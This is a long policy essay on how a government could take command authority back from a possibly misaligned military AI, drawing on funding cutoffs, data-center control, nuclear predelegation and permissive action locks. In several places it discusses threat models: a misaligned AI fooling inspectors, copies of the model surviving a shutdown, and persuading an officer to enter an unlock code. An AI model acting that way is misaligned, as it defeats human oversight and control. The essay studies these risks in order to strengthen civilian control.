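Skeptics can reply that G is partly a matter of choice. If the army could rebuild its human staff in one year instead of three, G would fall from 30 to 10 and the total cost of revoking to 15. Revoking the AI's authority would then be the better choice even at 2 percent, because the expected cost of keeping it would still be 20. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point without numbers, arguing that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions reduce the cost of interrupting an AI.

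*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes software that tracks what junior staff can do and gives them tasks at the edge of their ability, instead of having them watch an AI work. An army would also need to test how many of the AI's failures its officers can cover, because average accuracy alone could lead it to keep the wrong officers in practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives a constructed example in which two groups are equally accurate without AI, at 68 percent, but differ in how many of the AI's failures they can cover.

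A government could also lower G by reaching an agreement with its neighbor. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might do well to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. If both sides returned command to people, neither would face a faster opponent. But compliance would be hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI, and an inspector who found officers at a headquarters would still have to work out whether they were making the decisions or approving the AI's.

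The skeptics' reply also assumes that someone will prepare for revocation, but the leaders who trust the AI most have the least reason to do so. In the example, preparation is worth up to 20 to leaders who put the chance of misalignment at 5 percent, because it cuts the cost of revoking from 35 to 15. At 2 percent it is worth at most 5, because leaders who haven't prepared will keep the AI at an expected cost of 20, while those who have can revoke for 15. At 1 percent it is worth nothing, because keeping the AI has an expected cost of only 10.

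That calculation uses only what the leaders believe today. If they think they might learn something alarming next year, preparation is also insurance, like the reserves that armies routinely maintain and hope never to use. But much of this preparation is easiest early on, while the majors still remember how to run the headquarters, and in the minister's country that means doing it in the middle of the war.

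## Civilian control over money, contracts and computers

An AI that commands an army needs electricity, computers, technicians and usually a contract with the company that maintains it, all of which cost money. Skeptics can therefore argue that a defense minister could take back the AI's authority without the general staff's support if the legislature agreed to cut off funding.

### How a legislature could refuse to pay

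The power of the purse is a legislature's control over whether and how the government spends public money. Much of the US defense budget is available for only one year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill from November, would provide money "for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027". Equipment money usually stays available for three years and research money for two, so Congress has less control over spending on software than over salaries.

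The US Constitution also limits appropriations for raising and supporting armies to two years. The framers feared a standing army that a ruler could keep without the legislature's consent. The limit would do little against an AI, however. In 1904 the US solicitor general advised that it covers supporting an army in the strict sense, not the equipment the army uses. Software is closer to equipment than to soldiers' pay.

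A ban on spending for a named purpose is more precise. Congress could keep paying for the computers, the sensors and the staff officers, but forbid the Pentagon from spending money on any system that issues orders to units without an officer's decision. That would end a formal grant of command authority, but it might not end de facto delegation, in which officers still sign the orders.

### The 1973 cutoff of funds for Indochina

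Congress ended American bombing in Cambodia by banning spending on it. It had tried for three years to limit the wider war, mostly without success. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* lists the attempts. One was a proposal by Senators George McGovern and Mark Hatfield to force a withdrawal from Vietnam, which the Senate rejected by 55 votes to 39 in 1970. In January 1971, Congress did forbid spending on ground troops in Cambodia, but those troops had left six months earlier.

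The last US troops left Vietnam by March 1973 under a ceasefire agreement, but American aircraft kept bombing Khmer Rouge forces in Cambodia. Congress passed a bill that cut off money for combat in Cambodia and Laos. President Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. Nixon and Congress then agreed on a later deadline of August 15, and Congress extended the ban to North and South Vietnam. Congress put the ban in a spending bill, which passed the House 278 to 124 and the Senate 72 to 14. It put a similar ban in a stopgap funding bill, and the House approved the final version 266 to 75. Nixon signed both bills on July 1, the first day of the new fiscal year, when another veto would have left much of the government without money. The bombing stopped on August 15.

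The U.S. Congress (1973) also worded the ban broadly. It barred spending that would support combat "directly or indirectly", and after the deadline the ban also covered money from earlier laws, so the administration couldn't continue the bombing with leftover funds.

Congress set similar deadlines for operations in Somalia and Rwanda in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007) concludes that cutoffs worked much better than the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit the president's use of force without Congress's approval. As of 2007, Congress had never used that law to force a president to withdraw troops.

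This precedent helps the minister less than it appears to. Nobody had to take over the work of the pilots who stopped bombing Cambodia, but if her legislature stopped paying for the AI, officers would have to start directing the country's own air defense at once. Congress also acted only after American troops had left Vietnam. It had kept paying for them while their number fell from 539,000 in June 1969 to 21,500 in January 1973.

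A legislature could partly solve this problem by choosing a suitable deadline. The 1973 ban took effect after 45 days, and the Somalia ban after more than four months. The minister's legislature could allow two years and pay for staff training in the same bill.

A ban also works only if officials obey it. In October 1984, Congress barred US agencies from spending money to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Officials in the Reagan administration kept them supplied anyway, with money from foreign donors and from secret arms sales to Iran. An army would need much less outside help than that to keep running an AI it had already installed.

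### Congress and the war with Iran

The United States began fighting Iran in late February 2026. By early December, Congress had neither authorized the war nor ended it, despite several chances to stop funding it.

Most of the attempts to stop the war were war powers resolutions. The Senate passed one for the first time in June, by 50 to 48, on its tenth attempt. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon seeks $80 billion from Congress for Iran war* (2026) called that resolution largely symbolic because it didn't fully carry the force of law. The Senate rejected another by 51 to 48 on November 19, in its fifteenth such vote of the year, according to the Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). By then the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion.

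Attempts to restrict the war's funding had also failed. Senator Tammy Duckworth proposed an amendment to the annual defense authorization act that would have cut off money for the war, but it failed along party lines, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). In July, the House voted 216 to 214 for a $95 billion budget plan, partly to pay for the war, according to Republic World's *House Republicans Narrowly Approve $95 Billion Package For Iran War*.

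In December, Duckworth tried the approach that had worked in 1973. She wanted to attach a ban on offensive operations to a stopgap bill that the government needed by December 11, and to offer money to replace munitions in return. The exceptions included defense against Iranian attacks and air-defense help that Congress had already authorized for allies (Jewish Insider, *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds*, 2026). The administration already described most of its operations as defensive. In Kelly's *Democrats' Plan to End Funding for Iran War* (2026), policy expert Damian Murphy said such a ban is hard to write without leaving a loophole. Senator Peter Welch warned that the president could also move money around within the Pentagon.

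Any ban on AI command would need similar exceptions. Legislators would probably exempt air defense, since few would vote to leave their own cities undefended. Air defense is also where an AI's speed makes it hardest to replace. The army could then describe more and more of what the AI does as defensive. If the neighbor masses troops at the ceasefire line, even moving a brigade could count as defense.

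A president who wants to keep the AI can also veto the ban. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even a large majority must therefore put its ban in a bill that the president needs, as Congress did in 1973.

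Some legislators who won't vote for a war powers resolution seem willing to consider restricting funding instead. Senators Thom Tillis and Josh Hawley, two Republicans who voted against the November resolution, both suggested that they might do so.

### When Congress does nothing

A law that authorizes a war usually stays in force until Congress repeals it. Congress authorized force against Iraq in 1991 and 2002. The House voted to repeal both authorizations in 2021 and the Senate did so in 2023. JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains that the repeal failed because the two votes fell in different Congresses. The repeal became law on December 18, 2025, when President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025).

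The 1991 authorization covered about six weeks of fighting but remained in force for almost 35 years. The 2002 authorization lasted 14 years beyond the withdrawal of American forces from Iraq at the end of 2011. ASIL, a society of international lawyers, notes that presidents of both parties occasionally cited the two authorizations for other operations in the region. In the act that repealed both, Congress left in place the authorization it passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Seward (2025) reported in the *Washington Times*, although American troops had left Afghanistan four years earlier.

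The repeal was the first of its kind since Congress revoked the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, its authorization for the Vietnam War, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group. That earlier repeal took effect in January 1971, and American forces kept fighting in Vietnam for two more years.

Like these authorizations, the standing orders for units to obey the AI continue until somebody cancels them. A legislature could give the orders an expiry date instead. Those who wanted to keep the AI in command would then have to win a vote, and the minister would succeed if they lost it or never held one.

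Annual appropriations are supposed to run out if Congress does nothing. In practice, Congress often passes a stopgap bill that continues existing spending, and the military operated under such bills for all of fiscal year 2025, as the Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A program already in the budget can therefore continue even if no legislator has examined it. If Congress passes nothing, US law still lets agencies continue work that protects life and property, so soldiers stay at their posts during a government shutdown.

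### How Maven became a permanent expense

The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract for Maven in 2024 worth up to $480 million, and in May 2025 it raised the contract's spending limit to $1.3 billion.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, a change due to take effect by the end of September. He expected it to bring stable, long-term funding and faster adoption across the services, according to The News International. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from an intelligence agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone of our strategy".

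Congress can still refuse to fund a program of record, but the Pentagon now has a reason to request the money every year, and a legislator who objects has to find it in the budget and propose removing it. A system can become essential to a headquarters while costing too little to attract much attention. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $1.3 billion in one year, that would be about 0.12 percent of the $1.07 trillion in the Senate's draft defense bill.

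Maven is officially a decision-support system, so this funding doesn't show that Congress has paid for an AI commander. But a headquarters could gradually begin delegating decisions to Maven in practice without buying anything new. Congress would then keep funding the system through the same budget line, without voting on whether to approve the change.

### Money that lasts for several years

Recent defense spending has weakened annual control in a different way. In 2025, Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, to give the military roughly $150 billion on top of its regular budget. Congress made that money available until September 2029. The Senate Appropriations Committee found that the Pentagon had committed only half of it after almost a year, which suggests that some will still be available under the new Congress.

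The administration requested another $350 billion in this form for fiscal year 2027. The request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Yeni Şafak's *US Senate Democrats vow to block funding for Trump's Iran war* reports that after the November elections, Trump urged the Senate to pass the package at once because the incoming Democratic majority would block it. In mid-November, Legal 500 saw no clear path to passage. By passing such a package, a departing majority could fund several years of military AI before its opponents took office.

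Long contracts have a similar effect. The Senate Appropriations Committee supports them for munitions but warns that, without enough money in the regular budget, they tie up a growing share of the Pentagon's funds and make it harder to respond to new needs. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's request back into annual appropriations, mainly because annual money is steadier than one-time payments. Legislators who value annual budgets for their steadiness are unlikely to use each year's vote to reconsider whether a program should exist.

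Congress could still legally cut off money it has already appropriated, as it did in 1973 when it banned funding for combat in Indochina. But if the AI already has several years of funding, its supporters can keep it funded by blocking such a bill. With annual funding, they would have to pass a new bill each year.

In 2026, Congress was adding money for autonomous systems while it debated rules for them. The Senate's draft spending bill includes an extra $3 billion for a Pentagon group that develops and buys drones. The human-supervision rules that the Arms Control Association described in July are in the defense authorization bill, which negotiators were still finishing in December. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in that bill. The Senate also had a pending bill on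 how large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Who runs the computers

If the legislature won't act, a government could try to switch the AI off directly. Private companies run much of the computing behind classified American military AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computers that run the models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited for secret intelligence work. The Army also offers developers 50-year leases to build private data centers on its land, according to KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers*.

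The government may have to instruct a contractor to shut off the AI. The contractor would lose money and might sue, and US courts reached different results in 2026 on whether the Pentagon had lawfully excluded an AI supplier. But the contractor has no soldiers, and the government can stop paying it.

The Pentagon wants to own more of these machines. DefenseScoop reported in May that the Pentagon had requested $29.5 billion for government-owned supercomputers and the secure data centers to house them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* explains that ownership would free the Pentagon from commercial platforms it can't fully inspect. Ownership would also keep any company from obstructing a shutdown. But it would weaken the power of the purse, because the army would soon lose access to a rented computer if payments stopped,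 but could keep running its own with only electricity and a small staff.

Cutting the power to a data center would stop any model that runs only there. In the minister's country, new target lists and brigade orders would stop arriving. The power cut wouldn't stop software already installed on vehicles and munitions. A Harpy has what it needs on board to find a radar, and a drone that has received its orders may still carry them out.

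The AI might also run somewhere else, because a trained model is a set of files that engineers can copy to any site with suitable hardware. A sensible army would keep several copies so that an enemy missile couldn't disable its headquarters. At least one company, Armada, already builds small modular data centers for remote and contested places. Preparing the AI to survive an enemy attack would also make it harder for the minister to disconnect.

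Copies of the AI can't command anyone if units no longer accept their orders. Cutting the AI's access to the network that carries orders would therefore matter more than cutting its power supply. An army could make this easier by building drones that reject commands without a current code from an officer, much as some nuclear weapons stay locked without a code. If the drones accept any message in the right format, somebody may have to find and disconnect every copy of the AI.

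A complete shutdown would hurt the officers as well. Maven has replaced several older systems for analyzing data, so an American headquarters that lost it might also lose the maps and sensor feeds its staff would need to take over. The minister can let her officers keep those tools only if engineers have built the system so that technicians can disconnect only the part that issues orders.

### What legislators know, and what they want

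Civilians may have the power to end the AI's role but never use it. Tom Cole chairs the House committee that writes spending bills, which gives him as much formal control over military money as almost anyone in Congress, but he said he wouldn't support any restriction on the Iran war that the president opposed.

Legislators also rely on the military for much of what they know about it. In the spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Iran war had cost about $29 billion, and within weeks the Pentagon was seeking roughly $80 billion, mostly for the war. In November it put the cost at $48.3 billion. These figures have different dates and partly measure different things, but all came from the Pentagon. Suppliers provide information too. In 2024, Palantir's chief technology officer told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users and urged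 Congress to spend more on it.

Judging an AI's command would be harder still. A legislator would need to know which options the AI had rejected and what would have happened if officers had chosen them. If the AI had wrongly described a ceasefire offer as a trick, the committee might see only a convincing intelligence summary.

Skeptics can reply that Congress can also use its control of funding to get information. In December 2025, Congress held back part of Hegseth's travel budget until he released unedited videos of airstrikes in the Caribbean, and Seward reported that Hegseth was due to give footage to the armed services committees that week. Legislators could make the AI's funding depend on access to its logs, or pay for inspectors who don't work for the armed forces. This works best when they know what to ask for, as they did with the videos.

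### States without an independent legislature

In many democracies the government normally has a majority in parliament, so if the minister's cabinet colleagues want to keep the AI, they can probably pass a budget that pays for it. The legislature may not help her against them.

China's legislature is weaker still. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the National People's Congress approves the budgets party leaders submit. A Chinese legislator who thought an AI commander was misaligned would have no practical way to cut off its funding.

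Party control could nevertheless make revocation faster. Xi would not need a vote, a court ruling or a deal on a stopgap bill. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission and one of the country's most senior generals. A leader who can remove such a general can presumably cancel an AI's authority. The party also places political officers throughout the army to keep a rival center of command from developing, and the same concern may make its leaders reluctant to give an AI command at all.

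But if Xi wanted to keep the AI, no institution could overrule him. He might well want to, because an AI commander doesn't build its own power base, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and that gives a leader who worries about disloyal generals a reason to prefer one. A US president's opponents can put a ban in a bill he needs to sign, but opponents of a Chinese leader would have to persuade him or replace him.

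## How advance authority to use nuclear weapons was given and narrowed

In the 1950s, American officials feared that a Soviet surprise attack might kill the president before he could order a response. President Eisenhower therefore gave subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances without asking him, a practice called predelegation. It is the closest historical parallel to giving an AI command in case headquarters is too slow. Presidents kept the details secret for decades. Much of the chronology comes from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret government records declassified.

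### What Eisenhower allowed

In March 1956, the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* allowed only the president to authorize nuclear use in advance. Late that year, Eisenhower let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and for the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers.

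Eisenhower's instructions applied when a commander had no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that could trigger them. These included a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault, nuclear or not, on an area abroad occupied by large American forces. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have replied with nuclear ones.

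Eisenhower himself tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet the commanders to make sure they all understood it the same way. According to the National Security Archive, he also didn't want them to pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the Seventh Army's commander in Europe. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or his successor. The instructions in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also directed the commander to warn retaliating aircrews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

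These limits depended on the commanders' willingness to respect them. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for much of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Russian planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Feaver and Geers recount this in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, their 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber weapons. None of the declassified conditions covered planes still on the ground. LeMay was in effect a misaligned delegate, though he told his superiors what he meant to do.

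### Why Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions

In January 1961, the month President Kennedy took office, his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis.

The published documents don't explain why. A plausible reason is that a Soviet attack could still kill the president, as Eisenhower had feared, and canceling the instructions would have left nobody with clear authority to respond. Kennedy would also have been overruling a former supreme commander on a military question in his first weeks in office. A new defense minister who inherits an AI commander might hesitate to take back its authority for similar reasons.

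Defense Secretary Robert McNamara came to doubt the arrangement too. In January 1963 he worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version. Censors removed one observation from his memo, and he may have repeated his doubts there. Johnson approved the update on March 26, understanding it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

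### The narrowing of 1968

Johnson narrowed the instructions in October 1968, three months before he left office. The White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record the discussion on October 14. Under the existing orders, if an attack killed the president or he couldn't be found, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental or one of the two countries had nothing to do with it. Johnson's advisers proposed letting commanders make a limited response against one country and having them answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old plan. All the service chiefs at the meeting agreed to the change.

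Johnson approved it the next day. The Pentagon briefed the commanders on November 4, and the new instructions took effect on a date that is still secret, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). Almost eight years had passed since Bundy's warning. Nearly all of that delay came at the second step, when somebody with authority had to decide. Noticing a reason to revoke had taken very little time, and the Pentagon briefed the people who had to comply about three weeks after Johnson's decision.

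Even then, Johnson didn't remove the danger Bundy had described. A commander who couldn't reach the president could still start a nuclear exchange if he believed a nuclear attack had taken place. Johnson also left the 1956 air defense authority in place, and the Pentagon reminded commanders of it when it sent out the new instructions. A government that takes authority back from an AI may likewise leave air defense until last.

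Other policies had changed well before the emergency instructions did. A revised war plan had let the president spare China, and in 1967 NATO had moved away from an automatic nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay. Eisenhower had wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command were not free to discuss the instructions. Standing orders that put an AI in command would probably be classified too, so few people would be able to point out that they were out of date.

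It isn't clear that any president ever ended predelegation. Feaver and Geers, citing Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of it. But the analyst Bruce Blair found that it continued at least through the late 1980s, according to the National Security Archive. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed, more than six years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

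### Locks on the weapons in Europe

Kennedy was more willing to change the weapons than the instructions for using them. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, National Security Archive research reprinted by OpEdNews, reports that units with these weapons had orders not to fire without specific authority from the European commander. Those orders worked only if people followed them. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy worried that an ally might seize a weapon or a psychotic individual might fire one, and they stopped sending more weapons to allies until plans for locks were under way.

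A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on how the locks would work. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset code. Some bombs that were hard to refit would instead get a combination lock over the socket for the plug needed to arm them. Crews would keep the arming plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents.

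After the locks were installed, a crew that wanted to fire without permission could no longer do so just by disobeying orders, because it also needed a code that someone else might hold. Wiesner thought the equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorized use by military forces in a crisis. He did not think it could fully protect a weapon seized by an organized group, which might have time to bypass the lock.

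Wiesner estimated the cost of five versions of the program. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff. It would have cost $2.9 million and been complete by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, at $23.4 million, with completion planned for August 1964. Although Wiesner called it a crash program, and it covered one region and used locks that already existed in prototype, it was scheduled to take 26 months. In March 1963 the government gave the work the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

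Progress was slower outside that program. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the Air Force's new intercontinental missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report. Wiesner's plan had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that was too small for the existing locks and might be deployed close to the front. An army that wanted to add locks to thousands of small drones could face the same difficulty.

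The orders and memos don't identify a service that refused the locks. Wiesner mentions a concern, without saying whose, that hastily installed equipment might make the weapons less reliable. He answers that the devices were simple and that people by then generally agreed they wouldn't reduce reliability. But he concedes that a locked weapon would be useless if the code didn't arrive from a higher headquarters.

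### The always/never dilemma

Political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off by accident or without authority. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, letting more commanders fire makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal with a first strike, but it raises the risk that one of them fires without permission.

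Locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can seem to weaken deterrence, even if they work perfectly. If the codes are in Washington and an attack destroys Washington, the weapons in Europe may survive but be useless. An enemy who knows this has more reason to strike first.

A government that gives the codes for its nuclear weapons to more headquarters makes it more likely that someone can unlock the weapons after a surprise attack, but also more likely that someone will misuse the codes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each headquarters has an independent 60 percent chance of surviving the attack. If only one holds the codes, there is a 40 percent chance that nobody can unlock the weapons. If five hold them, that chance falls to about 1 percent. But if each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the codes, the chance of misuse over 40 years rises from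 about 0.4 percent with one headquarters to about 2 percent with five.

Wiesner proposed letting the government choose who held the codes. Any level of command could keep them, and in an emergency the government could release them to the American custodian at each weapon. He pointed out that releasing them would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. It would also remove the locks' added control in a crisis, when someone was most likely to fire without permission.

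The locks took power from aircrews, missile crews and allied units, but not from a general who had both predelegated authority and the codes. A commander with authority to act when no orders come from Washington needs everything required to give a valid order, including any codes. Feaver and Geers add that such a commander must therefore be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. Civilians could have recovered control from him only by keeping the codes themselves, but then his predelegated authority would have been useless in the situation for which Eisenhower had created it.

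Strict control can also lead people to get around it. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control": when restrictions might keep subordinates from doing their jobs, the subordinates have more reason to find workarounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. He told the senators that past reviews had found problems with rules and people more often than with hardware.

Drones that reject orders without an officer's current code would raise the same problem. They would be too slow to stop a mass raid if every order needed a new code. If the code were instead entered once each morning, the officer could let the AI's authority expire by doing nothing. But she might come to enter it out of habit, as officers elsewhere click "approve", or a busy headquarters might write a program to enter it for her.

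### How far the nuclear case applies to an AI

Skeptics can point out that Johnson narrowed the permission while the Soviet Union was still a threat. The Soviet nuclear arsenal was much larger than it had been in 1959. This counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument, that no government would dare to take authority back while a rival remained dangerous. The military chiefs also supported the change.

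But Johnson gave up very little. In terms of the minister's decision, the cost of switching (C) was new documents and some briefings, and the expected loss from being weaker in the meantime (G) was close to zero. G may even have been negative, because the old plan could have drawn the United States into a nuclear war with a country that hadn't attacked it. Johnson also didn't need to train anyone to do the commanders' work, because presidents had never stopped making these decisions and the commanders were to act only if the president couldn't. By contrast, the minister's AI directs brigades every day, so her officers lose practice.

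The locks are more encouraging for skeptics because they work whatever the delegate wants. An officer who keeps the only code can withhold it without first finding out whether the AI is misaligned. Wiesner also recommended building an improved lock into all future weapons, so that the option would always exist. A government could adopt the same rule for drones and command networks at the start of a war, when it would cost far less than refitting them afterward. But the lock would fail if the AI could persuade the officer to enter the code, or if she had no other way to defend the city.

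In the nuclear case, presidents delegated authority to humans. Eisenhower could send someone to question them, but a misaligned AI might give all the right answers to the same questions. A president could also dismiss any delegate without changing how the others worked, and could assume that none of them wanted a nuclear war for its own sake, though LeMay's remark shows how far a commander's judgment could differ from a president's. The American case also contains no example of taking nuclear authority back from a machine. Feaver testified that the technology to remove people from the launch sequence had existed for decades, but that every generation of leaders had considered using it foolhardy.

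No commander ever used the advance permission. If one had used it to stop a Soviet attack, it might have become popular and much harder to revoke, while if one had started a war by mistake, surviving officials would presumably have canceled it. With no results to judge, presidents had to rely on warnings like Bundy's, which for years weren't enough to change the policy. An AI that had fought a war would leave far more evidence, though victories alone couldn't show that its goals were right.

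No war ended between Eisenhower's instructions and Johnson's, so the case can't show whether a ceasefire would have prompted a government to take the authority back. Under the instructions, a commander's authority ended once he could reach the president. Feaver and Geers think that returning control to civilians this way would have been difficult in a fast-moving crisis, and nobody ever had to try. The minister's AI has no equivalent limit. It replaced officers who were present throughout but too slow, so restoring communications with them would not end its authority.

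## Whether military conservatism would help or hinder revocation

Skeptics can argue that military conservatism might make revocation much easier for the minister, because armed services tend to go back to their established ways when a war ends. Officers spend decades learning one way to fight, and their promotions depend on being good at it. An army that had let an AI move its brigades might therefore regard this as a wartime exception, like turning schools into hospitals, and want its human staffs back as soon as the fighting stopped, in which case the general staff would then support the minister.

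### Two theories of why armed forces change

The political scientist Barry Posen gives this argument a theoretical basis in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He treats armed services as large organizations that want to protect their budgets and independence and to reduce uncertainty. A new way of fighting threatens to make existing skills obsolete, and nobody knows whether it works until a war tests it. Posen therefore expects services to rarely innovate on their own. In his account, they change mainly after a defeat or when civilian leaders who fear a foreign threat force them to, often with help from a dissenting officer who knows the technical details.

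Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, disagrees in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thinks civilians and mavericks rarely succeed in changing a service in peacetime. In his account, change comes from respected senior officers who create a new career path, so that young officers who practice the new way of fighting can reach high rank. This takes about a generation, because those officers have to be promoted first. In wartime, Rosen argues, a service may have to discover that it is measuring success in the wrong way, and it often learns this too late. This would seriously handicap an army whose AI pursues a high ratio of enemy losses to its own side's, because the army would probably be judging its success by the same ratio.

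Posen and Rosen disagree about how much civilian ministers changed Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1930s. The RAF preferred bombers, and Posen credits the ministers with making it spend more on fighters in time for the Battle of Britain. Rosen gives them less credit and traces the air defense system to work that officers had begun much earlier.

If Posen is right, the minister can impose a return to human command from outside, especially if a few officers who distrust the AI help her. On Rosen's account, her order will change little unless the army also promotes officers who command without the AI. But both books explain why armed forces are slow to adopt new ways of fighting, which doesn't necessarily make them quick to give one up. Skeptics therefore also need examples of armed forces that gave up a way of fighting they had already adopted.

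### The US Tank Corps

The US Army formed its Tank Corps during the First World War. On September 12, 1918, George Patton's brigade took 144 Renault tanks into the St. Mihiel offensive in France, according to the U.S. Army's *The Birth of Armored Forces*. Patton thought better tanks could achieve much more and imagined the corps as an independent combat arm, but the Army's high command and Congress did not share his view. Less than two years after the armistice, the National Defense Act of 1920 abolished the corps and gave its tanks to the infantry.

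Some of this was conservatism. According to the U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks*, cavalrymen dismissed the tank as "deaf and blind" and thought it got stuck more often than it fought, and Army leaders backed them. The act that abolished the Tank Corps kept the cavalry as a separate branch.

Congress also wanted to save money, and the war that had required tanks to cross trenches was over. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, testified that tanks should go on supporting the infantry. Most armies agreed with him at the time, and the tanks of 1918 were slow and often broke down, so his reasons were technical as well as traditional. Budgets and peace can explain why the Army shrank, but not why the cavalry kept its own branch while the tanks lost theirs, which was probably due to conservatism.

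The act narrowed the role of tanks without getting rid of them. The minister would do something similar if her army kept the AI as an adviser to human commanders. But the Tank Corps was easy to abolish because it had existed for only about two and a half years, and infantry officers had never stopped commanding infantry.

The decision also didn't last. In July 1940, weeks after German tanks had helped defeat France, the Army created a new Armored Force. It had gone twenty years without a separate tank arm and changed its mind when a potential enemy showed what one could do. The minister's officers could point to a potential enemy on the day she proposes the change, because the neighboring country already runs a similar AI.

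### The reconnaissance drones of the Vietnam War

*Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) describes a larger reversal. The US Air Force's Lightning Bug was a jet-powered target drone fitted with cameras, which flew a preset route. Air Force drones flew more than 3,500 combat sorties during the Vietnam War. In December 1972, when the United States bombed North Vietnam heavily under monsoon clouds, Strategic Air Command flew 77 drone sorties to photograph the damage, while piloted RF-4C jets flew 12.

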